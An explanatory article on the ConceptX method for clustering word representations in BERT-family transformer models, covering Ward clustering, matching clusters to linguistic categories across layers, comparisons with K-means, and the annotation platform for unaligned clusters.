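# ConceptX and "Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models"

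## Encoded concepts: how word representations are grouped into clusters

ConceptX is a method for studying how a language model organises words internally. A model turns every word it reads into a long list of numbers. ConceptX groups similar lists and checks which groups correspond to categories people already have names for, such as past-tense verbs or words about religion. *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method and applied it to seven models: three versions of Google's BERT, plus RoBERTa, XLM-RoBERTa, ALBERT and XLNet.

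"Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models" is by Hassan Sajjad, Nadir Durrani, Fahim Dalvi and Firoj Alam of the Qatar Computing Research Institute in Doha, and Abdul Rafae Khan and Jia Xu of Stevens Institute of Technology in New Jersey. They presented it in July 2022 at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference. They wanted to know whether the clusters of word representations follow linguistic properties such as word form and meaning, which of these properties dominate, and whether the models also form clusters that fit no existing linguistic category.

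The name ConceptX refers both to the method in the NAACL paper and to a web platform that the same six people demonstrated at the AAAI conference in 2023. *ConceptX* (Alam, Dalvi and colleagues, 2022) describes the platform, on which annotators inspect clusters and label them. The platform suggests labels using the matching procedure from the NAACL paper, but the NAACL method runs without annotators.

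### Contextual vectors, and why not probes

All seven models are transformers, which process text in successive steps called layers, and each model has twelve. Before the first layer, a tokenizer splits the text into pieces, keeping common words whole and dividing rarer ones into subwords, and an embedding step looks up a starting list of numbers for each piece. Every layer then recomputes these numbers using information from the surrounding pieces. The list that a model computes for one occurrence of a word at one layer is called a contextual vector, and in BERT it has 768 numbers. Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) introduced the clustering in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, a hand-labelled study. Where the tokenizer had split a word, they averaged the vectors of its pieces so that each occurrence had exactly one vector.

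A word's vector depends on the sentence it appears in, so the same spelling can have many vectors, and these can fall into different clusters. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (2024), which follows the same clustering procedure, gives the example of several clusters that each capture a different facet of the word "trump".

Researchers usually use a probing classifier to find out what such vectors contain. They pick a property, such as part of speech, and train a small model to predict it from the vectors. If the predictions are good, the vectors contain that information. Dalvi and colleagues object that a probe finds only the properties somebody thought to test, which gives a "narrow view" of what the model encodes, and that the choice of property introduces the researcher's bias. Sajjad and colleagues add that a probe's result depends on how complex the probe is. They still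 regard clustering and probing as complementary, which seems right because the two methods can give different results. A probe can detect a faint signal in a few of the 768 numbers, while clustering responds to whatever separates the vectors most overall, so a property can be easy to probe for and yet form no cluster.

An encoded concept is a cluster of contextual vectors from one layer, formed without labels. The NAACL paper counts every cluster as an encoded concept, including those nobody can make sense of, so the word "concept" here doesn't imply a recognizable meaning. Dalvi and colleagues, by contrast, treated a cluster as only a candidate until a person had seen some meaning in it. The method only partly avoids predefined categories, since it still needs a list of human categories to identify what a cluster is about.

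### Merging vectors one pair at a time

ConceptX groups word representations by agglomerative hierarchical clustering. Each vector in a layer starts as its own cluster. At each step, the algorithm merges the two clusters whose merger least increases the spread within clusters, measured as the sum of squared distances between each vector and the mean of its cluster. This rule is called Ward's criterion, after Joe Ward, who described it in 1963. The algorithm stops when K clusters remain, where K is a number the researchers choose beforehand.

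For clusters $a$ and $b$ with $n_a$ and $n_b$ members and means $m_a$ and $m_b$, Murtagh and Legendre (2011), in *Ward's Hierarchical Clustering Method*, give the cost of a merger as

$$\frac{n_a n_b}{n_a + n_b}\,\lVert m_a - m_b\rVert^2$$

Suppose there are four points on a line, at 0, 1, 5 and 7, and K = 2. Merging 0 and 1 would increase the within-cluster sum of squares by ½ × 1² = 0.5, compared with ½ × 2² = 2 for 5 and 7, and 8 for 1 and 5. The algorithm therefore merges 0 and 1 first. Their cluster has two members and a mean of 0.5, so adding 5 to it would increase the sum by 13.5. Merging 5 and 7 would still add only 2, so the algorithm does that next, then stops because two clusters are left. Merging those two clusters, whose means are 5.5 apart, would add 30.25. The jump from 2 to 30.25 is a good sign that two is the natural number of clusters in these data.

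The procedure never undoes a merger, so it can miss the best grouping. With points at 0, 3, 5 and 8, for example, the first step joins 3 and 5 because that adds the least spread. One of the outer points must then join them, which leaves two clusters with a total spread of about 12.7. Pairing 0 with 3 and 5 with 8 would have given 9. Murtagh and Legendre describe step-by-step merging as a heuristic because guaranteeing the best grouping would take an exhaustive search, which is impractical on real data. They also warn that some software labelled as Ward's method expects squared distances as input and can build a very different tree if given unsquared ones. Sajjad and colleagues specify squared distances.

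### A quarter of a million vectors, a thousand clusters

Sajjad and colleagues randomly selected 250,000 sentences, about 5 million words, from a large collection of 2018 news. They dropped every word that occurred fewer than ten times and kept ten occurrences of each remaining word. That left 25,000 word types, or about 250,000 vectors per layer.

The authors cut the data to about 200,000 vectors because of memory limits. Hierarchical clustering needs the distance between every pair of vectors. With 200,000 vectors, there are about 20 billion pairs, which the authors estimate would require around 400 GB. Doubling the number of vectors would quadruple the memory needed. They considered shortening the vectors with a standard compression technique but decided against it because it might lose information. Shortening them would probably have saved little memory anyway, since the vectors themselves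 take up only about a gigabyte. The distances take up nearly all the rest, and the number of distances doesn't depend on the length of the vectors.

Because each word is capped at ten occurrences, a word that occurs fifty thousand times in the sample contributes the same number of vectors as a word that occurs ten times. For a word with many senses, the clusters can only reflect the senses that appear in those ten sentences.

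Two standard methods for choosing K, the number of clusters, failed to give a usable value. The elbow method plots the spread inside clusters against K and looks for a bend, after which adding clusters helps much less. Here the curve kept falling without a clear bend, and higher values of K produced many clusters with fewer than five words. Such small clusters can inflate the match rate, because ConceptX counts a cluster as matched when at least 90% of its words belong to one human-defined category. For example, a cluster containing only "good" and "great" matches "adjective" but is not very informative. The silhouette method measures how much closer each point is to its own cluster than to the nearest other cluster. It gave its best score at K = 10, which would have put about 25,000 vectors in the average cluster.

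The authors tried values of K, the number of clusters, from 200 to 1,600 in steps of 200. They chose 1,000 by judgement, as a balance between many tiny clusters and a few huge ones, and concede that it may not be optimal. At K = 1,000, the average cluster holds 250 vectors, or 25 words if all ten occurrences of each word fall in the same cluster.

Two checks support the choice. The curves showing how matches rise and fall from layer to layer kept largely the same shape with 600 clusters. They also did so on a second sample from the same news collection, which used words that occur between two and ten times and so had an almost entirely different vocabulary. Small differences appeared for two of the dictionaries used in the matching, and the paper attributes these to the many proper names among rare words. Both checks concern the shape of the curves. The overall percentage of matched clusters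 is less certain, because the "good" and "great" example gives a reason to expect it to change with K.

### Would K-means have done better?

Given the memory problem, hierarchical clustering may not have been the right tool. Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani (2024), in *Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models*, compared it with K-means, which needs far fewer computing resources. K-means starts from K provisional centres, assigns each vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. It compares vectors only with centres, not with each other, so its memory use grows in proportion to the amount of data.

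There is no correct clustering of BERT's word vectors to compare the two algorithms against, so Hawasly and colleagues trained BERT further (fine-tuned it) on a tagging task, such as marking each word with its part of speech. This makes the vectors in the upper layers reflect the tags more closely, and a good algorithm should then recover the tags. Each algorithm's score is the average of two percentages. The first is the share of clusters in which at least 95% of the words carry the same tag. The second, coverage, is the share of tags that at least one cluster matches. Coverage matters because an algorithm could do very well on the first percentage by producing only noun clusters.

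The table shows both percentages for the last layer, with 600 clusters throughout. "Semantic tags" mark kinds of meaning, such as person or place, and "CCG" is a very fine-grained set of grammatical categories.

| Tagging task | Hierarchical, 222,000–245,000 vectors | K-means, same vectors | K-means, 797,000–923,000 vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 47.8% matched, 60.0% covered | 60.2%, 60.0% | 68.3%, 75.5% |
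| Semantic tags | 46.8%, 50.7% | 58.8%, 59.7% | 68.0%, 67.2% |
| CCG | 67.2%, 22.6% | 70.5%, 23.6% | 76.8%, 25.9% |

On identical data, K-means matches or beats hierarchical clustering in every case, and more data improves the results further. CCG coverage stays low, partly because only 600 clusters were available to cover well over a thousand tags. K-means also needs much less memory and processor time. For parts of speech, hierarchical clustering took about 450 GB and 14 hours for 245,000 vectors, while K-means took under 14 GB and 9 hours for 906,000.

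The "good" and "great" effect probably doesn't explain K-means' higher match rate. It should have favoured hierarchical clustering, which produced more of the small clusters and had a median cluster size of 275 words, against 319 for K-means. Hawasly and colleagues also counted only clusters with more than five distinct words. A more likely explanation is that K-means can revise its assignments. Its result still depends on the starting centres. On the points 0, 3, 5 and 8, K-means finds the better grouping at once if it starts with centres at 0 and 8, but gets stuck on a worse one if it starts with centres at 0 and 3. Hawasly and colleagues therefore ran it from ten different starts.

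If another algorithm finds more tag-like clusters in the same vectors, some of the clusters that matched nothing in the 2022 results may have failed to match because of the merging procedure rather than the model. It is hard to say how many, since the comparison used fine-tuned models, whose vectors are already closer to the tags.

The reduced computation also made it practical to study larger models. Hawasly and colleagues clustered vectors from Llama 2, a model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. At layer 20, 27.5% of clusters matched a part of speech, and the clusters covered 55.6% of the tags. When they first removed words that occurred fewer than 5 or more than 1,000 times, which halved the data, the match rate fell to 22.2% and coverage to 28.9%. Some tags, such as determiners, consist of a few very frequent words, so the filter removes them. Sajjad and colleagues capped the occurrences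 of frequent words instead of removing the words, but ten vectors for "the" are still very few to form a cluster.

Later work is less favourable to K-means. *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* (2025) used it because it scales, but cautioned that it assumes spherical clusters and may miss irregular boundaries. That is true, but it is hardly a reason to prefer hierarchical clustering, because Ward's criterion minimises the same sum of squares and also tends towards compact, round groups. Stronger evidence comes from *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (Yu, Garg and colleagues, 2026), from Sajjad's present group at Dalhousie University in Canada. Three language models ranked clusters by how well each explained a classifier's output on a given text. Hierarchical clustering came first in three of the twelve combinations of model and dataset, K-means in one, and the group's own new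 method in the other eight. The new method learns a fixed set of code vectors and needs about 2.5 GB for 500,000 vectors.

If the new method is excluded, the judges ranked hierarchical clustering above K-means in seven of the nine combinations of model (RoBERTa, Llama 2 or Qwen2.5) and dataset, although some of the gaps are smaller than the variation between runs. Which algorithm does better therefore depends on the test. K-means is better at recovering grammatical tags from a model trained on them. Hierarchical clusters look somewhat better for explaining a decision about a film review or a toxic comment, but on news stories the judges ranked K-means higher for two of the three models, though only barely for Qwen2.5. Neither test measures quite what ConceptX was designed to measure, which is how untuned models group words.

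### One occurrence, one cluster

K-means and hierarchical clustering assign each occurrence of a word to exactly one cluster, whatever the choice of K. For example, when a German footballer's first name starts a sentence, the word is a first name, is German, relates to football, and is in first position. Dalvi and colleagues could attach all four labels to a cluster in which every word has all four properties. But the word's vector cannot belong to one cluster with other German names and to another with other sentence openers. Hierarchical clustering partly relaxes this limit, since its tree of mergers can place a cluster of footballers inside a larger cluster of athletes. However, the tree allows only for groups within groups, and "German" and "football" overlap without either containing the other.

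Much current interpretability research starts from the opposite assumption. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) describes dictionary learning as treating each vector as a weighted sum of a few features from a large set. If models store information this way, a cluster captures only the combination of features that dominates the distances between vectors and misses the weaker features.

*Beyond Linear Concepts* (Specht, Krey and colleagues, October 2026) also uses clusters, but does not force each token (a word or piece of a word) into exactly one. It compresses each layer's vectors to 50 dimensions with UMAP, a technique designed to keep neighbouring vectors close together, and then looks for dense regions of any shape. Each token gets a degree of membership between 0 and 1 in every cluster. These degrees need not add up to 1, so a token can also belong to no cluster.

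Across models from GPT-2 to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, Specht and colleagues found that the median share of tokens that fell into some cluster was about 45%, declining from roughly 65% in early layers to 40% in later ones. ConceptX assigns every vector to a cluster. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Specht and colleagues did not test ConceptX, they worked with different models, and the share depends on settings such as their minimum of 50 tokens per cluster. Still, if anything like half of all occurrences lie in no dense region, a fair number of the vectors in a ConceptX cluster are probably there only because the method must assign every vector to a cluster. Graded membership has not solved the problem of scale either, since the clustering step limited Specht and colleagues to about 100,000 tokens, fewer than half of what Sajjad and colleagues used in 2022.

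## Alignment: which human categories the clusters match, by model and by layer

The human categories against which Sajjad and colleagues checked their clusters, which they call human-defined concepts, fall into four groups:

- Lexical concepts cover capital letters (casing), prefixes and suffixes, any other string of letters that words share (an n-gram), and whether a word comes first or last in its sentence.
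- Morphological and semantic concepts are 48 part-of-speech tags, such as "past-tense verb", and 73 semantic tags, such as "month of the year".
- Syntactic concepts are 22 chunking tags, which mark a word's place in a phrase ("first word of a noun phrase"), and the 1,272 CCG tags, which record what a word combines with. The tag for "in" in "in the US", for example, describes a word that takes a noun phrase on its right to form a prepositional phrase.
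- Linguistic ontologies are WordNet, a lexical database that sorts words into broad senses such as motion or food, and LIWC, a set of word lists that psychologists use to relate vocabulary to traits such as age and personality.

Categories based on spelling, position or word lists can be labelled directly, but part-of-speech, semantic and syntactic tags depend on the sentence, since "run" can be a noun or a verb. "Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models" therefore uses BERT-based taggers, trained on hand-labelled text, to label the news sentences. On test data, the taggers reached F1 scores (a measure that penalises both missed and false labels) of 94.9 for CCG and between 96.2 and 96.9 for the other three tag sets. These errors use up part of the 10% margin that the matching rule allows, so a few clusters probably failed to match because of the tagger.

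### The matching rule and its printed formula

Alignment is the paper's term for a match under the 90% rule, which concerns the share of the cluster's words. The formula in the NAACL paper is different. In simplified notation, it is

$$\Lambda_\theta(z,c)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \dfrac{|z\cap c|}{J}\ge\theta\\[4pt] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $c$ is the set of distinct words in the cluster, $z$ is the set of words in the human-defined concept, $\theta$ is the threshold of 0.9, and $J$ is the number of words in $z$. The formula thus divides the overlap by the size of the human category instead of the size of the cluster.

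Suppose a cluster has 20 words, 19 of them comparative adjectives such as "taller", and the data contain 150 comparative adjectives in all. Dividing by the size of the cluster gives 19/20 = 95%, which is a match. Dividing by $J$, as the printed formula does, gives 19/150 = 12.7%, which is not. To match under that formula, a cluster would need at least 135 of the 150 comparatives but could contain any number of other words, so a single cluster holding the whole vocabulary would match every category.

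The printed denominator $J$, the size of the human category, is almost certainly a mistake for the size of the cluster. With 25,000 word types spread over 1,000 clusters, hardly any cluster could hold 90% of a category as large as singular nouns, so dividing by $J$ would make the paper's match rates impossible. In their example of "good" and "great", Sajjad and colleagues count the share of the cluster's words that are adjectives, and Dalvi and colleagues had already worded the rule that way. Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2022), in *On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models*, keep the letter $J$ but define it as the size of the first of the two concepts compared, which is the cluster. Hawasly and colleagues explicitly divide by the size of the cluster.

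A cluster can therefore pass the test without covering its whole category. The cluster in the example passes although it misses 131 comparatives. Any number of clusters can also match the same category, so a high score doesn't mean that a model has one cluster for each part of speech. In the K-means test by Hawasly and colleagues, fewer of RoBERTa's clusters than BERT's matched a part of speech (56.8% against 68.3%), yet they covered slightly more of the tags (77.8% against 75.5%). They suggest that BERT stores its concepts more redundantly.

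Tiny clusters, such as one containing only "good" and "great", can easily match a category by chance. Suppose 30% of all words are singular nouns and clusters are random. All the words in a cluster would be singular nouns 9% of the time for a cluster of two, and about 0.2% of the time for a cluster of five. A cluster of 20 needs at least 18 singular nouns to match, which would happen about four times in a hundred million. A cluster also needs to match only one of well over a thousand categories, which gives small clusters many chances. Durrani and colleagues use the same minimum size and 95% threshold as Hawasly and colleagues. Sajjad and colleagues mention no minimum size.

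### Results for the seven models

The overall score is the percentage of clusters that match at least one human-defined concept, averaged over a model's layers. BERT-cased, unlike BERT-uncased, distinguishes capital from lowercase letters. mBERT and XLM-R (XLM-RoBERTa) were trained on text in many languages.

| Model | Any category | Part-of-speech tags | Semantic tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLNet | 43.6% | 17% | 10% |
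| BERT-cased | 47.2% | 13% | 7% |
| RoBERTa | 50.1% | 18% | 10% |
| BERT-uncased | 50.4% | 16% | 9% |
| ALBERT | 51.6% | 17% | 9% |
| mBERT | 66.0% | 26% | 16% |
| XLM-R | 72.4% | 24% | 11% |

A cluster can match several categories at once, so the category figures can add up to more than the total. Spelling produced the highest figures and the widest spread. N-gram matches reached 48% of clusters, and suffix matches ranged from 1% in BERT-cased to 25% in XLM-R. Casing matched 7% to 11% of clusters, while prefixes and first or last position in the sentence each matched less than 1%. WordNet categories matched 11% to 21%, and LIWC categories matched 5% to 16%. In BERT-cased, for example, one cluster contains religious words, another parts of the face, and another verbs of motion.

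Syntactic tags matched less often, at most 14% for CCG and 7% for chunking. Sajjad and colleagues conclude that the models don't organise syntax in the way these tag sets do. The chunking result may have a simpler explanation. "Dogs" gets one chunking tag in "dogs bark", where it starts its phrase, and another in "the dogs bark", where it doesn't. A cluster of plural nouns would therefore mix the two tags and match neither, however well the model represents phrases.

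The low rank of chunking may also depend on the set-up. Durrani and colleagues clustered the words of a film-review dataset into 600 groups per layer. In BERT-cased, chunking was the best matched of the four tag sets, at 27.3%, followed by semantic tags (23.5%), CCG (20.6%) and parts of speech (17.6%), which is nearly the reverse of the order in the news data.

The part-of-speech figure for BERT-cased also varies, from 13% in the table to 17.6% on film reviews, while Dalvi and colleagues found 30% in the last layer alone. They had also removed closed-class words, such as determiners and prepositions, and every word that occurred more than ten times. Casing matched 23% of their clusters, about twice the highest average in the 2022 comparison, perhaps because rarer words include more names. The percentages are therefore most useful for comparing models under one set-up, and shouldn't be read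 as measuring how much grammar a model contains.

### Does harder training teach a model more grammar?

Sajjad and colleagues speculate that models match more human categories when their learning task is harder. mBERT and XLM-R, which had the harder task of learning many languages, match more categories than the English models. BERT-uncased, which had to learn English without the help of capital letters, matches more part-of-speech and semantic tags than BERT-cased. The BERT comparison rests on a single pair of models, with gaps of three and two percentage points.

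For the multilingual models, "Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models" gives another explanation, at least for the n-grams. A tokenizer that serves many languages has to fill its vocabulary with short, reusable pieces, so it splits English words more often. On the news data, mBERT's tokenizer produced 13% more pieces than BERT-cased's. Because a split word's vector is the average of its pieces' vectors, words that share a piece start out partly alike. If two words each have three pieces and share one, a third of each average comes from the same starting vector. Clustering then groups such words whether or not the shared letters mean anything.

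The n-gram category is also easy to match. In the hand-labelled study, Dalvi and colleagues took the most frequent string of two or more letters in each cluster and checked whether it reached the threshold. Matches in the 2022 data include "ex" and "ace". If the 48% figure belongs to XLM-R, which is likely given the suffix results, only about 24% of its clusters matched another category but not an n-gram. Many of the n-gram clusters may also match a more interesting category, but how many can't be determined from the overall score of 72.4%.

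Spelling doesn't rule out the suggestion entirely, because mBERT also has twice BERT-cased's share of part-of-speech matches, 26% against 13%. Some of that difference could come from word endings. A cluster of words ending in "-ed" will often match a verb tag, and Sajjad and colleagues show one that matches both the suffix and a verb-phrase tag. But suffix clusters are most common in the early layers, and part-of-speech clusters peak much later. At its best layer, mBERT reaches 38.9% for part-of-speech tags and 30% for semantic tags, which is 18 and 15 points above BERT-uncased. Shared word endings are unlikely to explain all of the difference.

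The film-review results support the idea less. XLM-R leads BERT-cased only on part-of-speech tags, 20.6% against 17.6%, and trails it on semantic tags, chunking and CCG. ALBERT, which was trained only on English, beats XLM-R on those three tag sets by 4 to 11 points and almost equals it on parts of speech. Durrani and colleagues didn't include mBERT, so its lead in the news data remains unexplained. The models also differ in architecture, training data and objective, and Sajjad and colleagues say separating these factors would take more controlled experiments. On present evidence, subword splitting explains a good part of the multilingual lead, and the case that harder training contributes to it is weak.

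A higher alignment score also doesn't mean a better model. XLNet outperforms BERT on GLUE, a collection of English comprehension tasks, but has the lowest overall alignment of the seven models. It scores higher than BERT-cased on both part-of-speech and semantic tags, so its lower overall score must come from other categories. The word lists are a likely source, because BERT-cased does particularly well on them.

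### From spelling to grammar, layer by layer

The categories appear in much the same order in every model except ALBERT. N-gram, suffix, WordNet and LIWC clusters are most common in the first layers and become rarer in higher layers. Clusters that match part-of-speech, semantic and syntactic tags become more common and peak at around layers 8 to 10 of 12. No category consistently dominates in the last layers.

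Sajjad and colleagues attribute the early spelling clusters to subword splitting. They explain the early match with word lists by the fact that WordNet and LIWC classify a word without regard to its sentence. The starting vectors also contain nothing about the surrounding words, so the lists fit their clusters well. As the layers add context, occurrences of the same word move apart according to how the sentence uses it, so a fixed list fits less well and tags that depend on the sentence fit better. They suggest that the last layers adapt to the training objective of predicting words, and that the clusters there reflect this task more than any linguistic category.

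In the hand-labelled study, Dalvi and colleagues found that suffix clusters in BERT-cased peaked in the lower-middle layers, while other n-gram clusters declined steadily from the start. This is likely because suffixes often carry grammatical information. For example, "-ful" turns a noun into an adjective, whereas the letters "ome" have no particular grammatical function. They also found that clusters of sentence-opening words appeared only in the last layers, which surprised them because BERT's starting vectors already include each word's position.

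Casing is a spelling feature, but its alignment rises through the layers like that of the part-of-speech and semantic tags. This is because more than 98% of the clusters that match it consist of named entities, such as people and places. A cluster of German towns matches "starts with a capital" even if capitalization didn't influence the grouping. The casing result is therefore stronger evidence that the models group names than that they group words by capitalization.

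The models differ most in the last layers, where XLNet and mBERT lose many of their part-of-speech and chunking clusters while BERT keeps most of them. mBERT also has fewer clusters that match LIWC word lists, with 65 at its best layer against 186 for BERT-uncased. Sajjad and colleagues suppose that a model learning many languages needs grammar more than it needs LIWC's semantic categories. N-grams may also leave fewer clusters to match LIWC in mBERT, because every layer has exactly 1,000 clusters and n-grams account for many of them in the early layers, where LIWC clusters would otherwise be most common.

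ALBERT's curves are much flatter, and all the categories are still present in its last layers. The paper's explanation is that ALBERT uses one set of parameters for all twelve layers, whereas the other models have separate parameters for each. This is plausible because a layer that has to work in every position can specialise less, but ALBERT is the only model of this kind in the comparison.

Probing results also place syntax in the upper-middle layers. Sajjad and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Nelson Liu and colleagues in which probing classifiers for chunking and CCG were most accurate on layers 7 and 8 of BERT. Probing and clustering can give different results, so their agreement here lends some support to the finding.

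*Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* examines three models of program code. Spelling again dominates their lower layers, but syntactic matches peak sooner, in the early and middle layers, and then level off or decline. This fits the explanation from context, because the role of a token such as "public" or "!=" is mostly clear without its neighbours, so a model of code needs fewer layers to sort tokens by syntax.

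### How many matches would chance produce?

Sajjad and colleagues report no chance baseline, so there is nothing to compare a score of 47% or 72% with. One could shuffle the words among clusters of the same sizes and count the matches again. For clusters of 20 or more words, the score would probably be close to zero, as the example with singular nouns suggests. A stricter comparison would use an untrained model with the same tokenizer. Words that share pieces would have similar vectors there too, so a fair number of n-gram clusters would probably appear without any training.

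Alignment scores can be high when categories are easy to match, as they are in code models. In CodeBERT, 328 of 350 clusters reached the 90% threshold for some syntactic label, but together they covered only half of the labels. *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* warns that the repetitive syntax of code can inflate probe accuracy, and the same must be true of alignment.

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) measured how well clusters match categories of meaning, correcting for chance. They tested more than 40 language models on 1,049 items from classic psychology experiments, in which people had judged how well each item fitted a category such as furniture or birds. They clustered the models' vectors with K-means, using as many clusters as there were human categories. They then compared the clusters with the categories by adjusted mutual information,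 which is 0 on average for random groupings and 1 for identical ones. Unlike the ConceptX score, this measure compares the two groupings as a whole, so a model scores lower when one category is scattered over several clusters.

All the models Shani and colleagues tested matched human categories better than chance. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60 and equalled or beat models a hundred times its size. The average was about 0.45 for the starting vectors and about 0.55 at each model's best layer, so most of the agreement is present before the model uses any context. This fits the early peak of WordNet and LIWC. Agreement then rose further in later layers, whereas Sajjad and colleagues found a decline. The difference may arise because Shani and colleagues placed the items in controlled prompts, so varied sentences couldn't separate the occurrences of a word.

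OLMo-7B's score rose from near zero to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 steps of training, so these categories come from training rather than from the architecture or the tokenizer. Across the models, neither the number of pieces in a word nor the way it was split correlated with the results. This doesn't conflict with the subword explanation for n-gram clusters, because the psychology items test meaning rather than spelling. In OLMo-7B, the layer that handled these categories best moved from 29 to 23 during training, so the layer at which a category peaks can depend on how long a model has trained.

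Even a good score for matching human categories leaves out much of what people know about them. For example, people consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. Shani and colleagues compared people's typicality ratings with the similarity between each item's vector and the vector for its category name, and for most models the correlation was below 0.2. ConceptX can't detect differences in typicality because its matching rule counts every member of a category equally.

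## Unaligned clusters and the ConceptX platform for labelling them

A cluster is unaligned if it does not reach the 90% threshold for any human-defined concept. The share of unaligned clusters ranges from 27.6% in XLM-R to 56.4% in XLNet. Sajjad and colleagues argue that many of these clusters combine existing categories, and that others are new concepts that need richer labels.

One unaligned cluster in the paper mixes place names with the adjectives formed from them. The semantic tag set has one tag for places, such as "Japan", and another for origins, such as "French", while the part-of-speech tags separate nouns from adjectives. The cluster therefore matches no single tag, although most people would see at once what its words have in common. Another cluster contains verbs of thinking in several forms. Past-tense, present-tense and "-ing" forms each have their own part-of-speech tag, so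 none of these tags covers 90% of the cluster's words. A third cluster also mixes verb forms, and none of the word lists captures the similarity in meaning between its verbs.

Dalvi and colleagues had already sorted the unaligned clusters in BERT's last layer into three kinds. Some combine two known categories, such as a cluster of singular and plural nouns for food and plants. Others have an obvious common property but no matching category, such as a cluster of compound words. The researchers could see no pattern in the rest.

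### Do combinations of known categories explain them?

Categories can be combined with "and" or with "or". "A verb and about thinking" is narrower than either category alone, while "a past-tense verb or a present-tense verb" is wider. Only an "or" combination can match a previously unaligned cluster, because if 90% of the cluster's words belonged to both categories, it would already match each one. But widening a category can only add matches, and a category that combined all 48 part-of-speech tags would match every cluster.

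Sajjad and colleagues loosened the matching criterion in two ways. First, they merged fine tags into coarse ones, for example six verb tags into "verb" and four noun tags into "noun", which raised BERT-cased's part-of-speech matches from 13% to 42%. Second, they kept the fine tags but counted a cluster as a match if several tags together covered 90% of it. The table's last column is the sum of their figures for one, two and three tags.

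| Model | Unaligned | Still unaligned with coarse tags | Covered by up to three part-of-speech tags (all clusters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLNet | 56.4% | 44.7% | 38% |
| BERT-cased | 52.8% | 38.5% | 38% |
| RoBERTa | 49.9% | 37.1% | 42% |
| BERT-uncased | 49.6% | 36.4% | 41% |
| ALBERT | 48.4% | 36.0% | 45% |
| mBERT | 34.0% | 22.3% | 60% |
| XLM-R | 27.6% | 19.0% | 65% |

Coarse tags raised BERT-cased's part-of-speech alignment from 13% to 42%, but its overall alignment rose by only 14.3 points, so about half of the newly matched clusters already matched something else. Across the seven models, coarse tags account for 21% to 34% of the previously unaligned clusters.

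Chance probably explains little of the gain. Even if 60% of all words are nouns of some kind, a random cluster of 20 words would contain at least 18 nouns only about 0.4% of the time. The bigger problem, which also arose with capital letters, is that a cluster of football terms would consist mostly of nouns even if grammar played no part in forming it.

Sajjad and colleagues also write that a combination of three categories can explain a majority of the clusters. This is true of mBERT and XLM-R, but in the other five models the share is between 38% and 45%. The claim appears in a passage about unaligned clusters, but even if it refers only to those, it is false for BERT-cased. In that model, 25% of all clusters need two or three tags. Even if all of these had been unaligned before, they would make up less than half of the 52.8% of clusters that were unaligned.

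However, these figures imply that 58% of XLNet's clusters need seven or more tags to reach 90%, which is hard to believe. Every cluster must reach 90% once enough tags are allowed, and the share of clusters that need a given number of tags falls from 17% for one tag to 1% for five and 0% for six. The test probably included a condition missing from the description, in which case the true coverage could be higher.

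### What an annotator sees

A person has to examine the words in any cluster that no existing list explains. Alam and colleagues built the ConceptX platform for this purpose. It displays each cluster as a word cloud, with frequent words in larger type. Annotators can also read the sentences that the words came from and search Google for unfamiliar words without leaving the platform. With the automatic labels, they don't have to work out by hand that a cluster contains past-tense verbs, for example.

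The annotator then answers two questions, the first of which is whether the cluster is meaningful. In the BERT study the possible answers were yes, no, and "don't know or can't judge", and an annotator who answered yes also named the cluster. Names run from general to specific, as in "semantic:entertainment:sport:ice_hockey", and a cluster can have several names.

The second question is whether neighbouring clusters, meaning those next to each other in the tree of mergers, would together form a meaningful whole. Alam and colleagues give the example of a cluster of Hindu names and a cluster of Muslim names. The answers recover some of the hierarchy lost when the algorithm stops at a fixed number of clusters.

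### The hand-labelled clusters in BERT's last layer

Dalvi and colleagues had annotators label 279 clusters, picked at random from the 1,000 in the last layer of BERT-cased. The annotators judged 243 of them (87.1%) meaningful. For 187 clusters, they also considered a neighbouring cluster, and in 142 cases (75.9%) they judged that the two made sense together.

These results suggest that most unaligned clusters are meaningful to people. On average, 52.8% of BERT-cased's clusters are unaligned, but only 12.9% of the hand-labelled clusters made no sense to the annotators. If the same share of the hand-labelled clusters were unaligned, at least three-quarters of those unaligned clusters would be meaningful. This is a rough estimate, because the hand-labelled study used a different selection of words and only one layer.

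Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.61 on the first question and 0.64 on the second, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If 87% of answers are yes, two people answering at random in that proportion would agree about 78% of the time, so the raw agreement of 92% on the first question is less impressive than it looks. Dalvi and colleagues compared each of three annotators with the consolidated answer instead of with each other. This probably inflates the agreement, since the consolidated answer drew on the same annotators' judgements. The kappa values cover only the two yes-or-no questions, so they don't measure whether two annotators would give a cluster the same name.

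The annotators produced 174 labels, of which 152 are semantic, 11 lexical, 10 morphological and one syntactic. Some of the semantic distinctions are finer than any standard tag set. For example, one cluster contains decimal numbers used as percentages, and its neighbour contains those used for amounts of money. BERT also separated land, sea and flying animals.

The 152 semantic labels don't show that meaning dominates the last layer, because annotators were instructed to look for a semantic property first, a syntactic one second and anything else after that. There are also more countries, sports and professions to name than suffixes. In the automatic comparison for the same layer, part-of-speech tags matched 30% of clusters and semantic tags only 10%.

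### From 279 clusters to a million labelled words

Dalvi and colleagues then used the labelled clusters to build BERT ConceptNet (BCN), a much larger dataset of words in context. They first tried giving each new occurrence of a word the label of the cluster with the nearest mean. This worked poorly, which they attributed to the clusters' irregular shapes. Logistic regression, a simple classifier that takes a contextual vector and estimates the probability that it belongs to each cluster, worked better. They trained it on 90% of the labelled data, and its precision on the remaining 10% was 75%.

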